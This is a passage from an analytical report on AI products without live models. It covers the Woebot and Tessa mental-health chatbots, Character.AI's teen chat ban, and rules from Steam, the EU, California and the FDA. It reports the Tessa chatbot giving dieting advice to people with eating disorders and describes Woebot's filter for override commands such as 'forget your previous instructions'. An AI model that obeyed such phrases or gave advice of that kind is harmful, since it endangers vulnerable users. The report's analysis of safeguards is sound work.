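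The most useful evidence for products without a text box comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), a study of adults using Sona, a generative AI chatbot. Before the conversations began, the app gave everyone a standard depression questionnaire, which they answered with buttons. One item asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Any answer above "not at all" alerted a team of clinicians. The chatbot did not choose, word or score the questions.

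In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) raised an alert this way. In the second group, which included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650 (20.5%) did. The researchers also used a language model to check each of the second group's conversations for signs of danger after it ended. Over 30 days, the system raised 284 alerts about 172 people, and 50 of the alerts came from conversations.

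The fixed question produced more than four-fifths of the alerts without a text box or any AI. It can also reach people who would never bring up the subject themselves. But the count doesn't show which method is more accurate, because nobody independently established who was in danger, and some people triggered several alerts. The 50 alerts from conversations are a reason not to rely on the questionnaire alone. Someone who feels fine on the day she fills it in may feel desperate a week later, and a product with only buttons won't detect the change unless it repeats the question.

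An alert is useful only if somebody responds to it. Glasner and colleagues had clinicians on duty who first tried to contact people after about 11 minutes on average. Even so, they reached only 31% of the people who raised alerts in the first group and 42% in the second. A small company selling a story app will probably have no clinicians.

Open conversation can also help people who aren't in crisis. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. Users of rule-based chatbots had also described many of the same benefits, such as a listener who is always available and doesn't judge. The feeling of being deeply understood seemed to be newer, which suggests that users would lose it if a menu replaced free text. Most of the 19 were satisfied users, so the interviews can't show how often such chatbots help.

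A maker can restore some of what users lose when it removes free-text input. Some of the researchers cited in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* suggest listing local helplines or letting users add contact details for trusted relatives, and neither requires a live model. The questionnaire for adults wouldn't suit a six-year-old, but the story app could have a button that calls a grown-up she has chosen with her parents. If a parent is hurting her, the button also needs to offer someone else.

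## What happened when real products scripted, removed or restored the live model?

The results were mixed. When Woebot Health added generative replies to its scripted chatbot, nobody suffered a serious adverse event in a two-week trial. When another company made a similar change to Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, the chatbot started giving dieting advice. Character.AI kept its live model but stopped teenagers from chatting freely with it, and smaller services with weaker safeguards began recruiting them.

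### How Woebot's script worked

Woebot is a chatbot that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as noticing a negative thought and finding a more balanced one. Its maker, Woebot Health, says its writers wrote every line of the scripted version and its clinicians reviewed what they wrote. For clinical programmes, the company also rated how closely the conversations followed established treatment.

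The scripted Woebot's conversations followed a large decision tree. When a user typed that she was stressed about work, classifiers (models that sort messages into categories) helped the software choose the next stored line. Because Woebot had a text box and ran models at run time, only the first of the three "no live AI" claims, that everything it said existed before release, was true of it. As with the action-selector design, someone who manipulated it could at worst get the wrong stored line.

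The company argued that language models weren't ready for mental healthcare because they invent facts and sometimes call users bad people or declare love to them. It also ran a trial to see whether it could add one safely.

### The Woebot trial

In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 American adults to one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in autumn 2023. Seventy-nine people got the rules-based version, and 81 got a version in which a model wrote some of the replies. The trial was double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. The main model was text-davinci-003, which is now very old.

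The generative version was much more restricted than an ordinary chatbot. Each message went through several checks:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm herself or someone else. If it found any, the message never reached the generative model, and the app offered a list of helplines. The rules-based version had this check too.
2. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions", and the app steered the user back to the exercise.
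3. The generative model received the remaining messages along with fixed rules, such as not diagnosing anyone and not giving medical advice.
4. Microsoft's content filter checked both the message and the reply for things like hate and self-harm.
5. Ordinary software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words before the user saw it.

Before the trial, testers tried the system with 42 invented users and found no broken rules. After the trial, two members of the research team read each of the 2,207 generated replies. Participants averaged about 27 generated replies and 267 conversational exchanges each, so most of what they read was presumably still scripted.

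| Measure | Rules-based version | Generative version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end (scale of 8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Bond after two weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that users said it had understood correctly | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
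| Average number of exchanges | 342 | 267 |
| People with at least one message flagged as concerning | 13 of 78 (17%) | 20 of 81 (25%) |
| People more comfortable afterwards with AI in mental health | 66% | 62% |

The only striking difference is that the scripted version misunderstood nearly a third of the problems people described, compared with 2% for the generative version. This is a drawback of scripting, because a stored sentence can be harmless in itself and still be the wrong reply to a particular person. Users don't seem to have minded much, since they liked the two versions about equally. The difference in flagged messages is small enough to be due to chance.

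At the end, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, but only 34% of the rules-based group did. If the only options were "generative" and "rules-based", about two-thirds of each group guessed "generative", so people couldn't tell the scripted chatbot from the one with a live model. A parent or patient probably can't tell from talking to a product whether it has a live model.

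Neither group had any serious adverse events, and the reviewers found that all 2,207 replies followed the rules, though they noticed four odd ones. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had typed something in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were "hungover", and the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

That could harm someone with a drinking problem, and Woebot's clinicians would probably not have approved it for the script. But it passed because it wasn't medical advice, a diagnosis, offensive language or an answer to an off-topic question. Like the incomplete theorem about compression software, the perfect score covers only the requirements somebody had written down.

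### What such a small trial can show

The trial shows that, even with 2023 technology, a company could put a live model inside a scripted product and almost always keep it within a few simple rules. It doesn't show how often the model would break those rules with many more users. The trial found no failures in 2,207 replies, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about one in 740. At that rate, if 10,000 users each got 27 generated replies, the model would break the rules about 370 times.

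For serious harm, the number of people matters more than the number of replies. Suppose the generative version seriously harmed one user in 1,000 every two weeks. The chance that a group of 81 people would include no such user is 0.999^81, or 92%, so the trial would probably have looked perfectly safe. But a product with a million users would seriously harm about 1,000 of them. (The same reasoning applies to the rules-based version, whose safety record in this trial comes from only 79 people.)

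Campellone and colleagues also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. This sensible precaution left out the people for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous. Two weeks is also too short to learn much about attachment. They didn't report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved, so we can't tell whether either version worked as a treatment.

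The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect differences between the groups. Woebot Health funded it, and all 15 researchers worked there, including those who judged whether the replies followed the rules. An outside group with a longer checklist might have failed some of the replies.

### Tessa's unannounced upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, paid for researchers to build a chatbot called Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the version they tested could give only a limited number of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they knew AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders and that Tessa, by design, "couldn't go off the rails".

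A company called Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce sentences that nobody had written in advance.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon told her how much weight she could lose each week and how many calories to cut. Maxwell pointed out that this might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. A filter for hate, sexual content and self-harm could easily have let the advice through, because it also appears in many ordinary diet leaflets. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

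NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA wouldn't have approved it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades and nobody at NEDA realised what this one did. Either way, the charity offered vulnerable people a chatbot it believed was scripted, months after that had stopped being true. The researchers' tests were no longer evidence about the product people were using. A better script couldn't have prevented this, but controls on who can change a released product might have.

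### The disputed advice about snacks

Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation, had already complained about Tessa in October 2022. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps, which she saw as encouraging the attitudes to food that her organisation tries to counter. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the advice quickly disappeared from Tessa.

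Rauws says this reply was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it and it wasn't part of the original program. Both could be right, because Cass could have added a scripted line of its own. But Fitzsimmons-Craft may be mistaken, and the line was in the original script, or Rauws may be mistaken, and it came from the generative feature, which arrived at some point that year. A dated copy of the script would settle the question.

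If Rauws is right, scripting alone didn't make Tessa safe. A scripted product can output only what somebody has approved, so its safety also depends on who can add lines and whether an expert on eating disorders has to read them first. The original researchers could vouch for their own script, but not for anything another company added later.

Ostroff argued that it makes no difference to someone with an eating disorder whether a rule or a model produced the words. That is true of the harm from a single reply, but a scripted reply is easier to fix. After Ostroff complained about the snack advice, somebody could delete it, and Tessa wouldn't give it again. Rauws said that Cass had dealt "right away" with an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but a few months later Tessa gave Maxwell dieting tips. It isn't clear what Cass had changed, and two incidents are weak evidence.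 Still, we would expect repeated problems with a generative feature, because deleting one bad answer doesn't stop a model from generating another.

Removing Tessa also left people with less support. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years and had described Tessa as a replacement resource, although it later said the two decisions were separate. Tens of thousands of people had turned to the helpline each year. Without Tessa, NEDA could offer them a screening tool and a map of resources, but no person or chatbot to talk to.

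### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would gradually shrink. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators. The company was also facing several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. Teenagers got formats such as Stories instead, and adults kept the chatbots.

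The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. The company promised a new age-checking system, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes enforcement as weak and says that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people were still getting in. The chief executive told a court that the company restricted teenagers' chats for several months before ending them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

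The ban also depends on who owns the company. When the company went bankrupt, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. The winning bid of over $32 million includes the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, and the buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards. But the buyer could still let new teenage users chat with those models.

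Losing a chatbot can also be painful. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company hadn't addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but said the restrictions took away something that helped them cope. They wanted time to adjust and something to use instead.

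*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the language of Reddit posts before and after 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut off more of the relationship.

These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a change only if it made a companion completely unavailable or if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly to it. Reddit posts also come disproportionately from people who feel strongly enough to post, and a sad post doesn't establish that its writer has a clinical condition. But the study is a good reason to plan the removal of a live model carefully. It cites an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned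 before a chatbot went away. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' warning.

### Who recruited the departing users

*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, June 2026) found that teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives after the ban, and that small developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau interviewed four of these developers.

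Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026. He said people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". His core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and launched it in March. He promoted it on chat servers and kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting it. He had nearly 400 users by the time of the interview.

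Minh Luong's OpenCharacter was far bigger, with 100,000 users. He got the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said users from Character.AI communities had arrived "almost immediately". It isn't clear how many came after the ban. Users could connect models with the safety training stripped out, which would "pretty much say anything". Luong ran the service alone until he sold it.

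The fourth developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania. He and his wife read flagged content themselves. He had raised the app's minimum age from 13 to 16, but said stronger age checks would drive users away.

Many of the dozens of services the Bureau reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them and see the photos people uploaded. He had also set up automatic emails to users who stayed away for several days. One said "I miss you" and asked about the user's boss.

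This moves the hazard to another supplier, just as the chlorine moved from the water plant to the bleach factory. Regulators and lawyers were at least paying attention to Character.AI, and it had the staff to respond to them. A teenager who moves to a site that one man runs from his flat may face the same hazards with fewer safeguards.

The ban's net effect therefore depends on how many teenagers moved to other services and how much more dangerous those services are. Suppose open-ended chat on Character.AI harmed 100 teenagers a year. If 20% of its teenage users moved to services that were three times as dangerous, those services would harm 60, and the ban would have prevented 40 cases. If 40% moved, the new services would harm 120, and the ban would have added 20 cases. A ban reduces total harm only if the share of users who move, multiplied by the relative danger of the services they move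 to, is less than one.

### How many teenagers moved?

Nobody seems to have measured how many of Character.AI's teenagers left for another chatbot, how many turned to something else, and how many stayed by lying about their age. The Bureau's interviews are good evidence that some users moved to other chatbots, because the developers described recruiting them and had little reason to invent it. But four developers' accounts aren't enough to work out those numbers.

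The available figures give only a rough sense of scale. Rijo explained in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) that the figure of 2.1 million minors in the auction counts American accounts with a declared age under 18. OpenCharacter and Seewa AI together had about 100,400 users, so even if all of them had been departing American teenagers, they would equal less than 5% of those accounts. But dozens of other services were available, including much larger ones. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that had between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK alone, though these figures don't show whether the users had moved from another service.

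Character.AI's own usage figures don't help much either. The chief executive reported about 12 million monthly users in an October 2026 court filing, while the states' notice, filed the same week, gave more than 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo points out that the chief executive didn't say whether his figure came from before or after the ban.

Even a reliably measured fall in usage could have several causes. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports that the number of teenage users had already dropped noticeably after earlier safety measures. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes users protesting advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models, which could also drive away adults.

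Surveys could provide better evidence, but the available ones weren't designed for this question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) draws on a survey of American teenagers that ended on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the announcement. In Pew's data, 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. A repeat survey would allow a comparison only if it asked about use in the past month, because a teenager who lost access in November 2025 would still truthfully say that she had used Character.AI.

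*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, has a category for posts about switching to other platforms, including tools users had built to help one another migrate. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, in which many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. But most of the teenagers' posts in *What Parents Can See* (2026) that named a platform still named Character.AI (62%), and only 2.6% named Janitor AI, a competitor. Counting the posts from before and after November 2025 separately would show whether those shares had changed.

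Synthetic control, a method from another field, could give a more direct answer. It estimates what would have happened without a particular event. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) combined activity on other parts of a website to match the past activity of its deepfake forum, then compared the two after regulatory and platform shocks. On one website, the numbers of posts and newly active contributors in the deepfake forum rose well above the estimate, which is consistent with people having moved there from elsewhere.

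Researchers could do the same with monthly visits to Character.AI's competitors, comparing them with visits to websites that the ban shouldn't have affected. The visit counts would include people of every age, so researchers would also need to ask teenagers which chatbots they used before the ban and which they use now. It would be best to ask soon, while they still remember.

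## Do platforms and laws treat pre-generated and live-generated AI differently?

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has separate rules for pre-generated and live-generated AI content. The EU's AI Act and California's chatbot law don't make this distinction directly. They regulate AI systems or chatbots, so a product with no live model can fall outside a rule even if it still has the hazard the rule was meant to address. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks first at what a product is for, and expects evidence even for scripted therapy.

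### Steam's two categories

Valve, which runs Steam, requires developers to complete its *Content Survey* before it reviews a game. Valve defines pre-generated content as anything the developer made with AI tools during development. It reviews this like any other content, checking that it isn't illegal, doesn't infringe anyone's rights and matches the game's marketing. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running. The same rules apply, but the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the model from producing illegal content.

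Valve accepts guardrails, which reduce the hazard, for most content that a model generates live. Where it thinks the legal risk is too high, it insists on eliminating the hazard, so it refuses live-generated adults-only sexual content. Valve might otherwise be unable to enforce legal limits or give customers what they expect.

These rules closely match the hazard of unpredictable output. Developers must disclose any adult content in the files they upload, even if players can't reach it. This is reasonable for stored content because somebody can search the files, but no developer could list everything a live model might produce.

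A story that a server writes overnight for one child fits neither category well, because the model writes it after development but while the game isn't running. Valve would presumably still want to know about the guardrails, since its reviewers can't read the story in advance.

In January 2026, Valve reworded the disclosure form. According to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, the form now concerns AI-made content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound and narrative. It no longer focuses on efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam's rules* interprets this to mean that developers needn't disclose code helpers, although Valve's documentation also lists code as an example of pre-generated content, which is not quite consistent with the form.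 If VGC is right, the form leaves out AI-assisted code, where AI's mistakes are hardest for players to see.

Steam's rules also don't exclude content that is harmful but legal. The bedtime story whose hero leaps from a window and flies breaks no law, copies no one's work and matches the app's advertising, so Valve could follow its own rules and still approve it.

Reviewers may not see much of the content anyway. Listening to 50,000 lines of game dialogue at five seconds each would take 69 hours. Valve normally tests a game within three to five days, but VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reported in November that reviews were taking up to 12 business days, largely because so many games needed a second one. A community count in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) found that half of October's new games disclosed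 AI content, compared with 1.7% in January 2024.

Valve has two ways to catch problems after a game's release. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* describes a button that lets players report illegal live-generated content while they play. Developers must also contact Valve and explain what is new if they want to change their survey answers after approval. This rule could alert Valve when a company adds a live model to a scripted game, much as Cass did with the chatbot Tessa, but only if the company reports the change.

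### Is a product with only stored output an AI system?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An app of stored stories takes an input (a tap) and returns an output (a story), but it matches them by a fixed rule that a programmer wrote.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that a system must be able to infer to count as an AI system, which suggests that the story app isn't one. But the guidelines also consider a system's whole life, including while it is being built, and don't require it to meet every part of the definition throughout. They exclude basic data processing only if no learning, reasoning or modelling happens at any stage. A maker could therefore worry that its app counts as an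 AI system because a model wrote the stories.

The story app probably doesn't count as an AI system. The Commission's examples are systems that learned how to produce their outputs, such as a spam filter that learns from labelled emails and then sorts new ones. The story app never learned which story to show. The model that wrote the stories is an AI system, but the app is a separate product that displays them.

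A symptom checker is a harder case. Suppose a model wrote 5,000 rules at build time about which answers should lead to "see a doctor today", and the finished app looks them up. No model runs in the app, but the Act's exclusion is for systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and people didn't define these. The collision-avoidance table in ACAS X raises a similar question, because a computer worked out its entries. Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't cover a calculator app written by a coding agent, which is surely not what the legislators intended.

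| Product | AI system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Child taps a cover and reads a stored story | Probably not | A programmer's fixed rule selects the story |
| Keyword search finds a stored story | Probably not | It works like a database query, one of the Commission's examples of basic data processing |
| A model picks the next stored story from past taps | Yes | It infers a recommendation |
| A scripted chatbot uses trained classifiers to choose its lines | Probably yes | It learned to sort messages, like a spam filter |
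| A symptom checker follows rules that a model wrote | Unclear | No model runs, but people didn't define the rules |

These conclusions are interpretations, since the guidelines don't cover stored output. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer matters less for many makers because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

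### Duties that stay with generated content

Some of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act still apply to content after the model has stopped running. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who must meet each duty.

The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI applies only to AI systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange. It does not cover systems that only give automated responses, so a simple scripted chatbot may not have to identify itself. But a scripted chatbot can also cause the deception this duty addresses. If a company gives it a human name and photograph, a lonely user might believe it is a person.

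A second duty applies to providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems under their own names. They must ensure that generated text, pictures, audio and video carry a mark that software can detect. For the story app, the provider is usually the AI company. The duty applies however long the stories are stored before a child reads them, so it remains even if the app has no live model.

But the marking duty doesn't cover source code, short sequences of numbers, or material that passes only between machines and that no person sees. These exceptions make sense if the aim is to stop people from mistaking AI content for human work, but they leave the duty of little help with insecure code, or with number lists that pass a preference for owls from one model to another.

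Deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as health. This includes a vaccine leaflet but not a story about a dragon. The leaflet is exempt if somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor controls its content.

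For this exception, the Commission sensibly requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so a spell-check isn't enough. But the exception depends on whether a review took place, not on how many errors it caught. The doctors in the simulated inbox had relevant knowledge and still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A publisher could employ equally qualified reviewers, miss a similar share of errors and leave the label off.

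Makers can also pass the labelling duty to a supplier. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) says, for example, that a company that commissions an advertisement isn't a deployer if it doesn't control whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, a health publisher that buys finished leaflets from a studio may have no labelling duty, although the studio would.

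These duties, set out in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act's timetable shortly beforehand. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

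Content generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label. A publisher that generated 10,000 health leaflets in July can keep showing them unlabelled for years, even though older leaflets are more likely to be out of date. It must label any leaflets it generates from 2 August onwards or have them reviewed.

### California's chatbot law and the toy bans

California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, is mainly about attachment and suicide. It covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know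 to be children to take a break.

The law has no general exception for scripted products, but many would fall outside its definition. For example, an app that shows the same 300 stories to everyone doesn't give adaptive responses. It is less clear whether the definition covers a menu-driven story with a live model, because the child only taps pictures, but the model may answer as a friendly dragon who remembers her.

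SB 243 could well cover a scripted chatbot that uses trained classifiers. Such a chatbot adapts its replies to what the user types, and users can become attached to it, as they did to the scripted Woebot. A maker that replaces its model with a script may therefore still have to comply with the law.

SB 243 also excludes video game bots that are limited to replies about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. A shopkeeper with twenty stored lines easily qualifies, and its maker can prove what it is unable to say, which is one of the clearest legal advantages of a script. A shopkeeper run by a live model with instructions to talk only about swords qualifies only as long as players can't get it to talk about something else.

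If a product falls outside SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, the law doesn't require its maker to have a suicide procedure. That is reasonable for a dragon story but less so for a mood diary with only buttons, whose users may be in just as much distress but have no way to describe it. The diary could ask a fixed question about suicidal thoughts and show a helpline, but SB 243 wouldn't require either unless the diary counted as a companion chatbot.

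California and New York go further with temporary bans on selling AI toys, due to take effect in early 2027. Which toys a ban covers depends on how it defines them. Under a definition like the one in SB 243, a bear that plays stored stories when a child presses its paw could stay on sale. So could a bear that uses speech recognition to find a stored story, if it doesn't try to be the child's friend. But the second bear still has a microphone, and a ban aimed at conversation doesn't restrict where its recordings go.

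### Scripted and generative therapy at the FDA

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) notes that the agency had approved apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy, but no generative AI tool for mental health. On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts what it should require of such tools.

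The main example was an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The committee thought it could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas, but worried that it might invent facts, miss signs of self-harm, or change its behaviour over time. Members wanted trials to count the emergencies the chatbot missed and to do more than compare users with people on a waiting list. They also wanted monitoring to continue after approval, including for overuse.

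The committee saw more risk in versions sold without a prescription, and the most risk in a version that would diagnose and treat several conditions without a clinician. For children and adolescents, it wanted much stronger evidence and continuous oversight by clinicians.

Scripted therapy software still has to meet FDA requirements. An FDA official explained in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) that existing rules for non-AI digital treatments used alongside ordinary care already require software validation, hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. Removing the live model therefore spares a maker some questions, such as how the model's behaviour might change, but the maker must still show that the treatment works.

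Some of the committee's advice would suit scripted devices equally well. It wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, whereas the Woebot trial excluded people at high risk of suicide from both groups. It also suggested a single button to reach emergency help, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). A script can miss an emergency too, and its medical advice can go out of date, so it needs monitoring after release even though it doesn't change by itself.

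Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how well generative therapy works. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth reported that his chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. A representative of the APA said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson's trial is evidence of benefit, but his team monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, which made the chatbot safer than it would be if patients used it unsupervised.

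The FDA meeting covered only products intended for medical use, and a company can avoid that category by calling its chatbot a wellness app. This is the largest gap in the FDA's approach, and it has little to do with live models. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, later argued that the distinction between medical and wellness products is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection also applies to scripted apps. A user in crisis may open one that has never been through a clinical trial, because its maker never claimed that it treats anything.

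## How should each claim be checked?

Most makers of products without a live model will never have to prove their claims to a regulator. Parents, buyers, app stores and journalists can still test a good deal themselves, because a single counterexample refutes any of the three claims. Confirming a claim is harder, and if the product uses a server, the decisive evidence is on the maker's computers and only the maker can give others access to it.

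### Everything generated offline

To support a claim that everything was generated offline, the maker needs a complete list of items with a cryptographic fingerprint for each, a short code that a program calculates from the file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file into 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The list therefore commits the maker to the exact wording of every story without showing the stories to competitors.

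For the app with 300 bedtime stories, the check would go like this:

1. The maker lists every story, picture and recording with its fingerprint. If a picture comes in two sizes, each size gets its own line.
2. Before release, the maker gives a copy of the list to somebody else, such as an app shop or a testing laboratory. Otherwise it could generate a story overnight and add it to the list in the morning.
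3. For each item, the maker keeps a review record with the fingerprint of the version the editor read, her name, the date, the time she spent and what she changed.
4. A tester opens stories on several phones, using accounts with different ages and reading histories, and saves what arrives.
5. The tester calculates the fingerprints of the saved items and looks for them on the list.

A story that isn't on the list refutes the claim of offline generation, once the tester has ruled out innocent explanations, such as a server that compresses pictures for slow connections. A listed story without a review record doesn't refute that claim, but it refutes a claim that the maker reviewed everything. Simple arithmetic can also discredit the review records. If one editor approved 10,000 stories in a 40-hour week, she spent an average of about 14 seconds on each.

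The fingerprints have to cover finished stories. Otherwise, the maker of an app that fills gaps in a story with stored phrases could pass the check by listing only the phrases.

A tester sees only some of the stories that the server sends, so it is better for the app to calculate every item's fingerprint and refuse to show any item that isn't on the list. This turns a rule for the maker's staff into an engineering control. The tester can check it by asking the maker to put an altered story on a test server and seeing whether the app rejects it.

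None of these checks measures quality. A story that makes jumping out of windows look safe can still have a fingerprint, a place on the list and an editor's approval.

### Searching the app for a model

No single test can fully check the claim of no inference at run time, because a model could be running inside the app, in the phone's operating system, on the maker's server, or at another company.

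The maker should first supply an inventory of every ready-made software library in the app and on the server, with version numbers, and every outside service that either one contacts. A tester then compares the inventory with the product. A component missing from the inventory is a bad sign even if it has nothing to do with AI, because the maker evidently doesn't know what it is shipping.

Anyone with the right tools can unpack an Android app and look for model files and the libraries that run them. Researchers have done this on a large scale, mostly to study how developers use AI, and their miss rates show how far to trust a search that finds no model.

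*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) scanned 46,753 Android apps with a tool that looked for words identifying known machine-learning libraries, and for model files by their name, folder and size. The tool found 1,468 apps with models on the device. In a test on 219 apps that used machine learning and 219 that didn't, it wrongly flagged none of the second group but missed 30 of the first, or 13.7%. (The paper reports 6.8%, which comes from dividing by all 438 apps.) The missed apps used less common libraries whose names weren't in the tool's dictionary.

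File names don't reliably show whether an app contains a model. Sun and colleagues examined 100 machine learning apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear convention for naming their models, with some using endings as vague as ".bin" and ".dat". Another 109 apps contained a library for running models but no model, so they would have to download one before running it. A tester who searches an app at installation should therefore search it again after using it for a while. Earlier, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) reported extracting models from only 71 apps and suggested that others may have hidden theirs or fetched them from the internet.

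Newer tools do better. Li, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, ran a keyword tool for about two months and picked out 56,682 AI apps from 7.3 million. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, compared that tool with their own, which uses a language model to infer what each component of an app is probably for. They tried both on 3,819 apps whose app store descriptions advertised AI. The keyword tool found AI in 603 of them and the new one in 1,366. They checked 86 of the apps that only the new tool had flagged, and 83 contained AI.

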